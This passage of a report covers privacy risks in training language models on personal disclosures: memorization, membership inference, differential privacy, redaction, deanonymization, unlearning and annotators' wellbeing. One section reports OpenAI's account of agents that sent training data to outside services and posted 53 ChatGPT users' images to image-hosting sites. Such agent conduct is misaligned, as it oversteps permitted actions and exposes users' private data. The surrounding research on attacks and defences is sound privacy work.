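Later studies disagree somewhat about how safe prompts are. Barbero and colleagues examined Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, and found that it could reproduce some of the questions verbatim. It was a million times more likely to produce some questions after training than before. This surprised the team, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, not for reproducing the question. But memorization may not explain the whole increase, because the team compared the same training questions before and after, and practice at mathematics might make a model better at producing mathematics questions of every kind.

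*From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, on examples it trained on and examples it didn't. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the loss was 0.16 lower on solutions the model had trained on than on others. After reinforcement learning, the gap was below 0.01. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training never pushed the model towards any particular written solution. This is reassuring about solutions, and by extension about forum replies, but it doesn't settle what happens to the questions, which correspond to disclosures.

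Reinforcement learning can also make a model reveal private information it memorized much earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used it to train three models on obscure factual questions that contained no email addresses or similar personal details. Before and after this training, they tested whether the models could produce the email addresses of 200 people in the Enron email collection, excluding addresses that could be guessed from a common pattern.

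| Model | Addresses recalled before, out of 200 | Addresses recalled after, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) | 31 | 74 |

None of the models was simply guessing more freely. In the training run that Zhang and Mireshghallah plotted, the model never produced any of the 100 invented addresses they used as a check. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused exactly as often as before, so a developer tracking only refusals and general ability would have missed the change.

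This seems to conflict with the Google result, where reinforcement learning weakened some memories. The results probably differ because the two teams rewarded different things. Zhang and Mireshghallah rewarded factual recall, which may have made the models better at retrieving whatever they had stored, including addresses. Unlike most developers who use RLHF, they did not penalize the models for moving away from the starting model. They also tested only one kind of personal data from one company. Their result is still a reason for developers to test for leaks after the last stage of training, even if an earlier version of the model passed.

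### Direct preference methods

DPO and its relatives have no separate reward model, so they lose the protection it provides. In the Google experiment, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with IPO memorized 18.2 percent of whole examples, and a 7-billion-parameter one memorized 19.5 percent. Those rates are about as bad as direct fine-tuning's and about 20 times RLHF's, though the comparison is imperfect because the team used different base models for IPO. Training with IPO led to the reproduction of only 0.6 percent of the file paths, and it isn't obvious why the result was so much better for those.

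Feng and colleagues at Amazon found a similar difference in membership inference. They used Stack Exchange questions and pairs of answers ranked by users' votes. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that an attack gives a random training example a higher score than a random example from outside the training data. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

On Mistral-7B, the attack on complete pairs scored 0.93 after DPO but 0.52 after RLHF. DPO makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, and the attack tests for that change. With only one of the two replies, the attack scored 0.80 or 0.76, depending on which reply was used. Older attacks that weren't designed for preference data scored between 0.54 and 0.63 on the same model.

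When the team switched to film reviews, with positive text always preferred, the score for complete pairs fell to 0.56 even after DPO. Mistral-7B had learned this simple rule within the first fifth of a pass through the data, so fitting the rest required little memorization of individual examples. No simple rule explains why a forum preferred "call his sister" to "it's his decision", so results for advice on personal problems are probably closer to those for Stack Exchange.

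These scores are averages, so an AUROC of 0.93 doesn't measure how many people an attacker could identify with confidence. Feng and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had the model from before alignment, or a similar one. That assumption is realistic for open models but not for most commercial ones, and they present their results as a practical upper bound.

Their theoretical analysis predicts that smaller datasets carry greater risk, which is worrying for mental-health projects. *LLUMI*, for example, used DPO with only a few thousand pairs. In the Amazon experiment, RLHF gave similar or better results by the team's reward measure, so protecting people needn't mean accepting a worse model. RLHF is more complicated to run, but a team working with disclosures has good reason to use it.

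### How far the results apply to personal text

The ranking of methods probably carries over from code to ordinary language. Pappu and colleagues repeated some of their tests on ordinary language, including Anthropic's collection of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on the larger model Gemini Pro. In these tests, the models memorized very few reward-model examples and less than 1 percent of reinforcement-learning prompts. The mechanism behind the ranking is also clear and doesn't depend on code, since some methods train the model to produce a text and others only pass on a score.

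The percentages are much less useful. The Google team looked at each model's single most likely continuation, but an attacker could try many times. Language also seems to matter. In a test on synthetic financial documents, Szep and colleagues extracted personal details from English and Spanish text more often than from German, usually by 2 to 4 percentage points. Their results from German hospital records may therefore slightly understate the risk for English-language forums.

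Most of the controlled experiments used models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Larger models can generally memorize more, and Zhang and Mireshghallah got the most addresses from the largest model they tested. But in the hospital study, fine-tuning didn't consistently make the larger models reveal more, so risk doesn't rise with size at every stage of training. Barbero and colleagues' method works only on open models, because it requires control over the input that companies don't normally give users.

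A memorization rate that would be acceptable for code may be unacceptable for personal disclosures. If a model memorized 0.9 percent of the 123,169 Reddit posts that OpenAI kept for its summarization project, that would be about 1,100 posts. Nobody has shown that this happened, and many of those posts would embarrass no one, but a low rate would be little comfort to the people whose memorized posts were embarrassing.

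### The 53 ChatGPT images

Disclosures can also leak without a model memorizing them, because developers have to store them to train on them. OpenAI keeps a running record of unintended actions by its models, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. On 25 September 2026 the company added that its agents, models that carry out tasks using software and websites, had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. Most of the data didn't come from users, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). But OpenAI had so far found 53 cases in which agents posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites.

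Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the images came from users whose data was eligible for training because they hadn't opted out. Mills called the incident the first publicly known case of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data. The links weren't publicly listed, which would have made the images harder to find, but anyone with a link could presumably open it. Hosting companies had removed most of the images by the time of the announcement, and OpenAI was still trying to get the rest taken down.

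*OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) gives the fullest account of how OpenAI says it de-identifies such data. OpenAI says it first removes account details, then uses a version of its Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. It said it couldn't link the images back to user accounts. It also said the leaks happened before it introduced new safeguards, and conceded, "This is not an appropriate use of this data."

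OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated, or when its agents had posted them, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Without those answers, outsiders can't judge how serious the leak was. Probably nobody suffered much if all 53 pictures were AI-generated cartoons, but if some were photographs of a rash or a bruised face, a relative could have recognized the person even with the account name removed. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that personal details might survive anonymization and leak while a model was working.

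Fifty-three is a tiny number for a service as large as ChatGPT, though OpenAI expected its review to take months and may find more. The case matters mainly because a safer training method would not have prevented it. Even if a developer uses RLHF instead of DPO and tests the finished model for memorization, an agent, an employee or an intruder could still copy the original files. Keeping fewer files and deleting them sooner would reduce that risk.

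If the de-identification really prevents OpenAI from connecting the images to accounts, the company presumably can't tell the people who uploaded them that their pictures were online.

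## How far do redaction, noise, synthetic text and deletion protect people?

OpenAI runs a version of its Privacy Filter over users' data before training on it, and anyone can download the basic version and test what it catches. Developers can also add random noise during training, train on invented posts instead of real ones, or delete a post when its writer asks. These methods differ a lot in whom they protect. For example, one of the most rigorous hides which reply an annotator preferred but leaves the woman's post unchanged.

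### Redaction

Older redaction tools look for fixed patterns, such as the layout of an email address, and tend to miss details that are personal only in context. Privacy Filter is a small language model that OpenAI (2026) trained to label text instead of writing it. It assigns every token to one of 33 classes. One class is for ordinary text, and the other 32 cover eight kinds of detail: names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each kind has four classes, which mark a token as the beginning, middle or end of a detail, or as a complete detail. A final step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, so the filter is less likely to mask only part of a phone number. Software can then replace each detail with a placeholder. The model runs on a laptop, so a research team can redact posts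 without sending them to an outside company.

On a large synthetic benchmark, the filter caught 98 percent of the text it should have masked. It did much worse when OpenAI tested it on short invented messages. It caught 86 percent of personal details when the message explained the detail first, as in "This is my home landline number", and 58 percent when the message contained only the detail. Postal addresses were the weakest category, at 41 percent with an explanation and 21 percent without. OpenAI warns that the filter does not guarantee anonymity and may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions. People with such names may therefore get less protection.

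OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version of the filter internally, which may do better on the company's own data. But fine-tuning a filter can make it worse at protecting third parties. On a synthetic collection of medical and legal questions, fine-tuning on a tenth of the training data raised the filter's F1 score, which combines missed details and false alarms, from 54.5 to 96.2 percent. That collection counts only details about the person asking as private, so some of the improvement presumably came from the filter learning to leave other people's names in the text.

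The filter has a more basic problem with the woman's post, which contains no name, address or number. It might mask "March", but it would leave her husband's illness, the abandoned medication and the promise, the details his sister would recognize.

### Identification without names

Facts that are harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. Suppose a town has 40,000 adults and a post reveals three facts about its writer. If the first is true of one adult in 50, 800 people are left. If the second is true of one in 20 of those, 40 are left, and if the third is true of one in 40 of those, only the writer is left. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and gender could single out 87 percent of the US population, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) note in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

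People also reveal such facts without stating them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. The team took comments from 520 Reddit profiles and had nine models guess up to eight attributes of each writer, including age, location, income and relationship status. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5 percent of its first guesses correct. The researchers judged the guesses against their own reading of the profiles, so the figure measures agreement with careful human readers, who may sometimes have been wrong.

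Staab and colleagues put the comments through a commercial anonymizer set to remove places, dates, ages, numbers and words like "husband". GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86 percent to 55 percent. The anonymizer worked best where people had stated a fact outright. Across the attributes it covered, accuracy fell from 85 to 44 percent on the most obvious cases, but only from 78 to 64 percent on cases the researchers thought took some reasoning. These tests used 2023 models, and current ones are far more capable.

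In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could go from knowing that someone is, say, a middle-aged nurse in Melbourne to knowing who they are. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and usernames from the material. The agent correctly identified 226 of them, and 90 percent of the identifications it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The team also tested interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent appears to have identified nine, although the team had to judge those matches by hand.

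Most people who post about illness or abuse are probably harder to identify than these Hacker News users and scientists. The Hacker News users had chosen to publish who they were, and a scientist's description of a project may lead to a paper with their name on it. The team acknowledges that its Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

The researchers tested whether a system could match two parts of the same person's Reddit history, since for ethical reasons they did not try to unmask pseudonymous users. When the two parts were separated by a one-year gap, the system matched about a third of users, and 99 percent of its matches were correct. Using only opinions about films, it matched 2.8 percent at the same standard. People who had written more were much easier to match. When only 90 percent of matches had to be correct, the system found 3.1 percent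 of users whose two parts had one film in common and 48.1 percent of those with ten or more.

This suggests the simple precaution of including only one post per person. Such a dataset is much safer than one that keeps each person's posts together, and most preference training doesn't need the history. The precaution fails if someone can find the original thread by searching for the post's wording, because the username there leads to everything else that person wrote.

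### Differential privacy

A redaction tool has to guess which details are dangerous. Differential privacy avoids guessing by limiting how much any single record can affect the outcome of a computation. Call two datasets *D* and *D*′ neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomized procedure *M*, such as a way of training a model, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set *O* of possible outcomes,

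$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance, which the simplest methods set to zero. If both were zero, changing the woman's record would not affect the likelihood of any outcome, but the model could not learn anything from anyone's records either. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, changing her record can make an outcome at most *e* (about 2.7) times as likely. This limit holds against every attack on the finished model, including future ones.

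Randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, is the easiest case to work through. Suppose an annotator has to choose between "call his sister" and "it's his decision". Before storing the choice, a program keeps it with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and otherwise flips it. At ε = 1 this is 2.718/3.718, or about 0.73. Someone who thought both choices equally likely and then sees "call his sister" in the dataset can be only 73 percent sure that the annotator chose it. At ε = 0.5 the program keeps 62 percent of labels, and at ε = 4 it keeps 98 percent, which hides very little.

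At ε = 1, about 27 percent of the stored labels are wrong, but researchers can still recover the overall pattern. If 80 percent of 10,000 annotators chose "call his sister", about 64 percent of the stored labels would say so, and anyone who knew the flipping rate could estimate the original 80 percent from that figure.

Randomized response hides the label, which protects the annotator from someone who wants to know their opinion. But the stored record still contains everything the woman wrote and both strangers' replies, so the method does not protect her or her husband.

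Protecting each record also fails to protect a person who supplied fifty. The values of ε add up, so fifty records at ε = 1 can give one person a total ε of 50, and *e*<sup>50</sup> is about 5 followed by 21 zeros. Suppose an annotator judges fifty pairs that all depend on whether a spouse may break a confidence, and takes the same side every time. At ε = 1, about 37 of the fifty stored labels will show that side, and guessing the annotator's view from the majority will be correct more than 99.9 percent of the time.

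To protect a man who writes fifty posts about his uncle's abuse, a developer has to treat all of his posts as one record. Researchers call this user-level privacy, and it generally takes more noise than protecting each post separately. Even then, the guarantee covers only what he wrote, not his sister's posts about the same events.

### PrivDPO

The standard way to protect a whole training example, called DP-SGD, is to cap how much each example can change the model and then add random noise to the combined change. It covers the post, both replies and the label, but the noise goes into every model parameter. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, tested it with direct preference optimization (DPO) on a 3-billion-parameter model, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. After ordinary DPO, the model favoured the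 reply people had preferred in 64 percent of test pairs. With DP-SGD it did so in 55 percent, and training took six times as long.

That is a poor result for a guarantee as weak as ε = 16, which allows one record to make an outcome almost 9 million times as likely. DP-SGD might do somewhat better with other settings, such as batches larger than the team's 64 examples, which would average out more of the noise.

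Jiang and colleagues therefore protect only the label, with a method called PrivDPO, published in August 2026. They observe that reversing a preference moves the model along the same line, because the text of the post and the replies determines the line, and the label determines only which way and how far the model moves along it. So a developer can randomize the step along that line and leave everything else alone.

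Let ψ be the size of the ordinary step, a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model still favours the rejected reply. Reversing the label would change ψ to ψ − 1. PrivDPO replaces ψ with

$$\tilde\psi=\begin{cases}\psi+\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\\[2ex] \psi-1-\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\end{cases}$$

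Suppose ε = 1 and the model is undecided between the two replies, so ψ = 0.5. PrivDPO takes a step of 1.08 with probability 0.73 and a step of −1.08 with probability 0.27. The opposite label would swap these probabilities, so someone who sees the step learns no more about the label than randomized response would reveal. The average step is still 0.5, as in ordinary DPO. If the developer had simply flipped 27 percent of the labels, the average would have been only 0.23, and the model would have learned too weak a preference.

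The table gives results on Anthropic's conversations at ε = 1. A lower loss is better, and accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the trained model favoured the reply that people preferred.

| Model | Loss, ordinary DPO | Loss, PrivDPO | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, PrivDPO | Accuracy, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.63 | 0.65 | 62.5% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 64.8% | 63.6% | 60.3% |
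| Llama3.2-3B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 66.2% | 64.9% | 62.7% |

The team also had GPT-4.1 compare answers from models trained with PrivDPO at the stricter ε = 0.5 with those from ordinary DPO models. An equally good method would win half the time. PrivDPO won between 40 and 49 percent of comparisons on Anthropic's conversations, between 43 and 49 percent on OpenAI's Reddit summaries, and just over 49 percent on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. So the loss in quality is fairly small. PrivDPO also worked on a model with 32 billion parameters and added almost nothing to the training time.

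As expected, PrivDPO made a simple attack on the labels less effective. After ordinary DPO, the attack's success rate was 7 to 10 percentage points higher for pairs in the training data than for other pairs. After PrivDPO at ε = 0.5, the difference was below 1 point.

PrivDPO protects one preference between two replies, during one pass through the data. A second pass doubles ε. The guarantee assumes that the attacker already knows the post and both replies. The team first fine-tuned the model on the preferred and rejected replies equally, so that this stage wouldn't reveal the preference, and the model therefore learned to produce both replies word by word. If a developer used the woman's thread this way, the model could memorize what both strangers told her, and PrivDPO wouldn't limit what the model retained of her post.

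Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient when prompts or replies are sensitive, which they consider uncommon. Their example of a non-sensitive prompt is a Reddit post from OpenAI's summarization dataset, which is mostly about relationships. It seems backwards to treat a stranger's account of her marriage as public but an annotator's opinion of its summary as private.

### Teaching a model to keep secrets

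A simpler approach is to train a model to prefer withholding private information. In August 2026, *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* proposed Privacy-Pressure Preference Mixing (P3M). P3M leaves direct preference optimization (DPO) unchanged but adds invented pairs of replies to the training data, in which the preferred reply withholds a made-up private identifier that the rejected reply reveals. The experiments mixed 269, 538 or 1,076 of these pairs with 1,000 ordinary ones.

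On a model with 2 billion parameters, adding these pairs cut the overall AUROC of a membership-inference attack from 0.80 to about 0.60–0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. Including the invented pairs in the test pulled down the overall score because the attack could barely detect them. With the most privacy pairs, the attack still scored 0.81 on the helpfulness conversations, compared with 0.82 without P3M, and 0.81 on the harmlessness conversations, compared with 0.80. Smaller amounts of privacy data seemed to protect the ordinary conversations a little, though each test involved only a few dozen examples from each source.

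P3M reduced the probability that the models assigned to the ends of the made-up identifiers, given the beginnings. But the comparison model had never trained on those identifiers, so there was no memorization to remove. The result shows that DPO can teach a model to avoid particular strings, but not that it protects secrets elsewhere in the data. The effect on safety was mixed. With the most privacy pairs, the smaller model's accuracy on harmlessness preferences fell from 46 to 43 percent, while the larger model's rose.

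P3M gives no formal guarantee because it doesn't limit how much one record can change the model. It makes some replies less likely, and the developer then checks whether a few known attacks still work. A better prompt or further fine-tuning might make those replies more likely again. The paper recommends P3M for studying trade-offs, not as a defence against extraction.

### Synthetic disclosures

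Developers can also train on invented posts that resemble real ones. In *Protecting Vulnerable Voices*, Jangra, De and colleagues (2025) made such a dataset for software that detects when people reveal personal information. They collected posts that 400 active members of r/lgbt had written across Reddit between 2016 and 2020, and labelled a sample by hand for 19 kinds of personal information. They then used three small models, which they ran on their own machines, to rewrite the revealing posts.

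Each model had instructions to replace details such as age, religion, job and location, but to keep the tone, slang and spelling mistakes. Another instruction was to change the subreddit. Given the woman's post, a model might write about a man in another town whose wife has stopped her treatment for Parkinson's disease. The two Llama models refused to rewrite some posts, even after three attempts, because of subjects like transphobic abuse and mental illness. A synthetic dataset can therefore lose some of the experiences that made the original worth studying.

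Jangra and colleagues tested how useful the synthetic posts were by training classifiers to recognize the 19 kinds of information. Accuracy was 68 percent on the original posts and 64 to 65 percent on the synthetic ones. The team seems to have tested each classifier on the same sort of posts it was trained on, so the comparison doesn't show how well a classifier trained on synthetic posts would handle real ones. In a separate test, 100 people tried to pick the real post over a synthetic one and succeeded 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. These results are encouraging for a detector, but they don't show that a chatbot trained on synthetic posts would give people in distress better answers.

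A rewrite can still leak the source text. To check for this, the team searched Google for each synthetic post, compared it with the Reddit pages among the top ten results, and discarded posts that were too similar. The amount of shared phrasing varied widely by model. On a scale where 1 means no shared phrasing with the original, Llama 2's rewrites scored 0.58, Llama 3's 0.89 and Zephyr's 0.95.

A search engine mostly finds similar wording, though, so it can miss events that a relative would recognize. A general instruction asked for a different story, but the list of details to replace did not include illnesses, so a rare diagnosis could survive, as could an unusual sequence of events. The team also scored each rewrite on how much of the original meaning it kept, and counted a high score as a success. Keeping the meaning makes the text more useful, but it could also identify someone. The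 work of Lermen and colleagues suggests that a language model would be a much tougher test than a Google search.

Rewriting posts one at a time is risky because each synthetic post is based on a single real person's post. A developer could instead train a generator on thousands of posts and have it write new ones, but the generator might memorize some of the originals. Training the generator with differential privacy reduces this risk, and everything it writes then has the same privacy guarantee, as long as nobody consults the originals again. But this method adds noise to the training, and the noise was severe when Jiang and colleagues applied differential privacy to whole examples. Posts that clinicians or volunteers invent avoid the problem, though they may be less realistic.

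### Deletion, retraining and unlearning

If the woman asks a developer to delete her post, the developer could do three quite different things.

A developer could delete a person's post from its stored data. This keeps the post out of future training and means nobody can later steal or leak that copy, as OpenAI's agents did with users' images. Deletion has no effect on models already trained on the post, or on copies other people have downloaded.

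The developer could also retrain, going back to a version of the model from before it was trained on the post and repeating the training without it, so that the post has no influence on the new model. Repeating the pretraining of a large model for one person would be far too expensive, but repeating a fine-tuning run is much more realistic because the datasets are much smaller. Developers could collect deletion requests and apply them all at the next scheduled run. However, the starting model may have been trained on the same thread during pretraining, and anything else made from the post, such as a reward model or a synthetic rewrite, would also need replacing.

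Approximate unlearning, which takes less computation than retraining, adjusts the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on the post. One way is to run training in reverse on the post, making its words less probable, while continuing to train normally on other text so that the model keeps its general abilities. Ideally, the result would be indistinguishable from a model retrained without the post, but a developer who hasn't retrained has no such model to compare it with. The adjustment can also go too far. If the model assigns the woman's words a much lower probability than similar words it wasn't trained on, an attacker might infer that someone asked for their removal.

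A model that stops producing a text may still retain it. In Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiments, email addresses surfaced after the models were trained on unrelated facts. The experiments didn't test unlearning, but they suggest that later training could also bring back text a developer thought was gone. A developer who relies on unlearning should repeat the tests after every later round of training.

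Deletion can also conflict with redaction. To delete the woman's post, the developer has to know which record is hers, and good de-identification removes that link. OpenAI's promise to erase deleted chats, for example, doesn't cover chats the company has de-identified. A developer could keep a separate, well-guarded key that connects records to accounts, but the key might leak. Her husband is worse off in either case, because he has no account and doesn't know there is anything to delete.

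Because the gaps differ, a careful developer would combine several of these methods.

| Method | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Readers, thieves and model users finding names, numbers and contact details | Details the tool misses, and stories that identify people without names | Loss of context |
| Randomized response on labels | Anyone learning one annotator's preference with confidence | The post, the replies, and people who supply many labels | Many wrong labels |
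| PrivDPO | The trained model revealing one preference | The post, the replies, the stored data, and people who supply many labels | Slightly worse answers |
| Differential privacy for whole records | The model revealing much about any one record | The stored data, people with many records, and facts that several people mention | Much weaker learning in the DPO test, and slower training |
| P3M | Possibly some known attacks on the model | Anything those attacks don't test, and the stored data | Uneven effects on safety |
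| Synthetic rewriting | Readers and model users seeing the original wording | Distinctive events that survive the rewrite, and the originals until someone deletes them | Some loss of accuracy and of difficult subjects |
| Deleting the record | Future training on that copy, and future leaks of it | Existing models and other copies | Little, if the developer can find the record |
| Retraining without the record | The new model revealing anything learned from that record | Older models, other copies, and the same facts in other people's posts | A repeated training run |
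| Approximate unlearning | The model readily repeating the text | Traces that other prompts or later training may bring out | Repeated testing, and possible damage to the model's abilities |

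## Who reads the disclosures, and what does the work do to them?

Contractors may read personal details that a redaction tool misses in a chat. Developers hire people to read and rate chats, then use the ratings to train models to give answers that people find helpful. Models can now do much of the rating, but developers still have to ask people whether an answer seems cold or flattering. These raters range from crowdworkers to psychiatrists, and they may see anything from one sentence to a whole conversation with notes on the writer's past.

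### Project Lily

The most detailed account of this work at a large developer is *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation that 404 Media published on 14 September. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, and Cox saw the project's instruction guides, Slack channels, rating system and real prompts. The contractors' work is meant to improve ordinary answers, for example by training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. The project is separate from the safety reviews that OpenAI had already announced, in which staff look at chats from users who seem to be planning to hurt someone.

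A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and sees a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractor summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several answers from ChatGPT. According to one guide, an excellent answer should be accurate, clear and "appropriately warm".

Contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, where they live. This could undo much of the protection of removing the name, especially if a contractor knew the woman.

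OpenAI told Cox that it runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter before contractors see them, and acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Cox found sensitive or personal information in some of the prompts but didn't quote any in order to protect sources, so readers can't judge how often or how badly the filter fails. The guides tell contractors to escalate any task that contains personal information, which may stop the next contractor from seeing it, but only after the first has read it.

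Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote to itself, which suggests that they didn't expect a human reader. Someone who works with the prompts also doubted that users know people may read them. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users this. The company didn't answer, but pointed to a help page after the article came out, according to Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Two users have since brought a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled people about how private their conversations are, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

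Other developers besides OpenAI use human readers. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it does, for users who have its training setting on. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. A notice like Google's is easy for a developer to provide, and it would let the woman decide what to type knowing that a stranger might read it.

### Meta's contractors

A year earlier, Business Insider had spoken to four people who reviewed conversations with Meta's AI through the contracting platforms Alignerr and Outlier. Smith (2025) summarizes their accounts in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*. The contractors said users gave their real names, phone numbers and email addresses, talked to the chatbot as if to a friend or lover, and sent selfies and explicit photos. They also said unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects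 than on similar work for other Silicon Valley companies.

Four people can establish that contractors saw this kind of material, but not how Meta compares with its competitors. Meta replied that it has strict policies on access to personal data, limits what contractors see and instructs them how to handle anything personal they come across. It added that contractors on projects to personalize its AI are allowed to see certain personal information. That exception makes some sense, since nobody can judge whether an answer suits someone without knowing something about them. But it means limits on access are weakest in the projects that use the most personal data.

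Smith points out that the practice is older than chatbots. In 2019, journalists found that contractors for Apple, Amazon and Microsoft were listening to recordings, some made by accident, from voice assistants and games consoles.

### Moderating violent and hateful material

Most of what researchers know about the effects of such work comes from studying content moderators, who review posts that may break a platform's rules. They read and watch a lot of hate, violence and sexual abuse. Annotators who train safety filters see similar material.

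Journalists drew attention to the problem first. In the best-known case, the outsourcing company Sama employed Kenyan workers to label harmful text for OpenAI. *Queering the Audits* (2026) cites Billy Perrigo's 2023 reporting that Kenyan annotators earned less than $2 an hour and had inadequate psychological support. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) notes that a Spanish court ruled that a moderator's mental illness was caused by the job, and that Meta settled a case accusing it of failing to protect moderators from psychological injury. Psychiatrists at a Barcelona hospital described a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024). These cases are good evidence that the work can make someone seriously ill, but they don't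 show how often it does.

Surveys give a rough idea of how the work affects moderators. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company in the entertainment industry. On a standard questionnaire about the past week, 24.4 percent had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third scored at a level associated with clinical depression. On a separate scale, 28.8 percent had low wellbeing. In an earlier survey that recruited moderators anonymously online, 34.6 percent had moderate to severe distress, and almost half scored at the level associated with depression. Moderators harmed by the job may have been more willing to answer that survey, so the newer figures are probably more reliable for the company they describe.

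Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often. They also had more symptoms of secondary trauma, the effects of exposure to other people's trauma. Greater exposure may explain both differences, but the moderators themselves reported how often they saw content they found distressing, and someone who is already anxious or depressed may find more of it distressing. The survey also had no comparison group, such as young customer-service workers in the same cities. Half of the moderators who had come from customer support said their wellbeing had improved since the move.

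Following people over time helps with some of these problems. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, tracked 311 people who reviewed graphic material at the outsourcing company TaskUs and attended its resilience training. Their average score for secondary traumatic stress hardly changed, from 21.1 in the first three months to 21.2 after about a year, on a scale from 10 to 50. Among the 131 who answered all three surveys, burnout rose from 16.9 to 18.0 on a similar scale. (The abstract calls this a decline, but a higher score means more burnout.)

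Those results are mildly reassuring, but they have major limitations. TaskUs employed the researchers and screened applicants for psychological risk before hiring them, and there was no comparison group that went without the training. More than half of the participants didn't complete the third survey. Some may have joined too late, but anyone who had quit because of the work would also be missing from that survey.

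### Reading about trauma and despair

An annotator who reads the woman's post, or the man's account of what his uncle did, has a different job from a moderator. The writer is asking for help, not attacking anyone, and there are usually no images. The annotator also has to think carefully about what the writer feels, whereas a moderator often decides within 10 to 30 seconds.

Very little research directly studies people who read disclosures in order to train AI. *Locating Risk* (2025) reviews evidence of burnout, secondary trauma, changed beliefs and PTSD among annotators, moderators and people who try to provoke models into bad behaviour, but describes the risks of disturbing content to workers' wellbeing as still underexplored. Evidence therefore has to come from people who do similar things for other reasons.

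Academic researchers may be the closest comparison, since many of them read accounts of suffering for months. *Secondary Trauma* (Williamson, Gregory and colleagues, 2020) includes a researcher's account of the distress of reading police and abuse case files. For *The Positive and Negative Impacts of Researching Emotionally Challenging Topics*, Brance, Skinner and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 staff at the University of Bath who studied subjects such as violence, abuse and mental health. Some had rarely been affected, but others described anxiety, disgust and sadness, and one recalled being unable to enjoy an ice cream. Some felt guilty that their role didn't let them do more for the people they interviewed. Many also found the work meaningful or said it had strengthened their relationships.

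The interviewees said the work was harder for people who had little control over their topics, had little training, or had lived through something similar themselves. One said it was like somebody "putting salt in a wound". Contract annotators probably face most of these conditions, and they can do even less for the discloser than these researchers could. An annotator who reads that a stranger wants to die can rank the answers and flag the task, but will probably never learn what happened next.

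Smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that this work can affect the people who do it. *INCRESE*, which presents a checklist for coding people's stories of recovery from mental illness, reports that coding improved some coders' wellbeing and worsened others'. *Outsourcing Transcription* warns that people who type up research interviews can suffer secondary trauma, and that they have received little attention in research ethics.

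Forum moderators read posts like the woman's every day. *Understanding the Needs of Moderators in Online Mental Health Forums* describes the satisfaction they get from helping and their difficulties, including distressing posts, an unclear role and the limits of text. But researchers have mostly studied the forums' users, according to *I Want to Be Stepping in More*, a study of moderators dealing with suicide crises.

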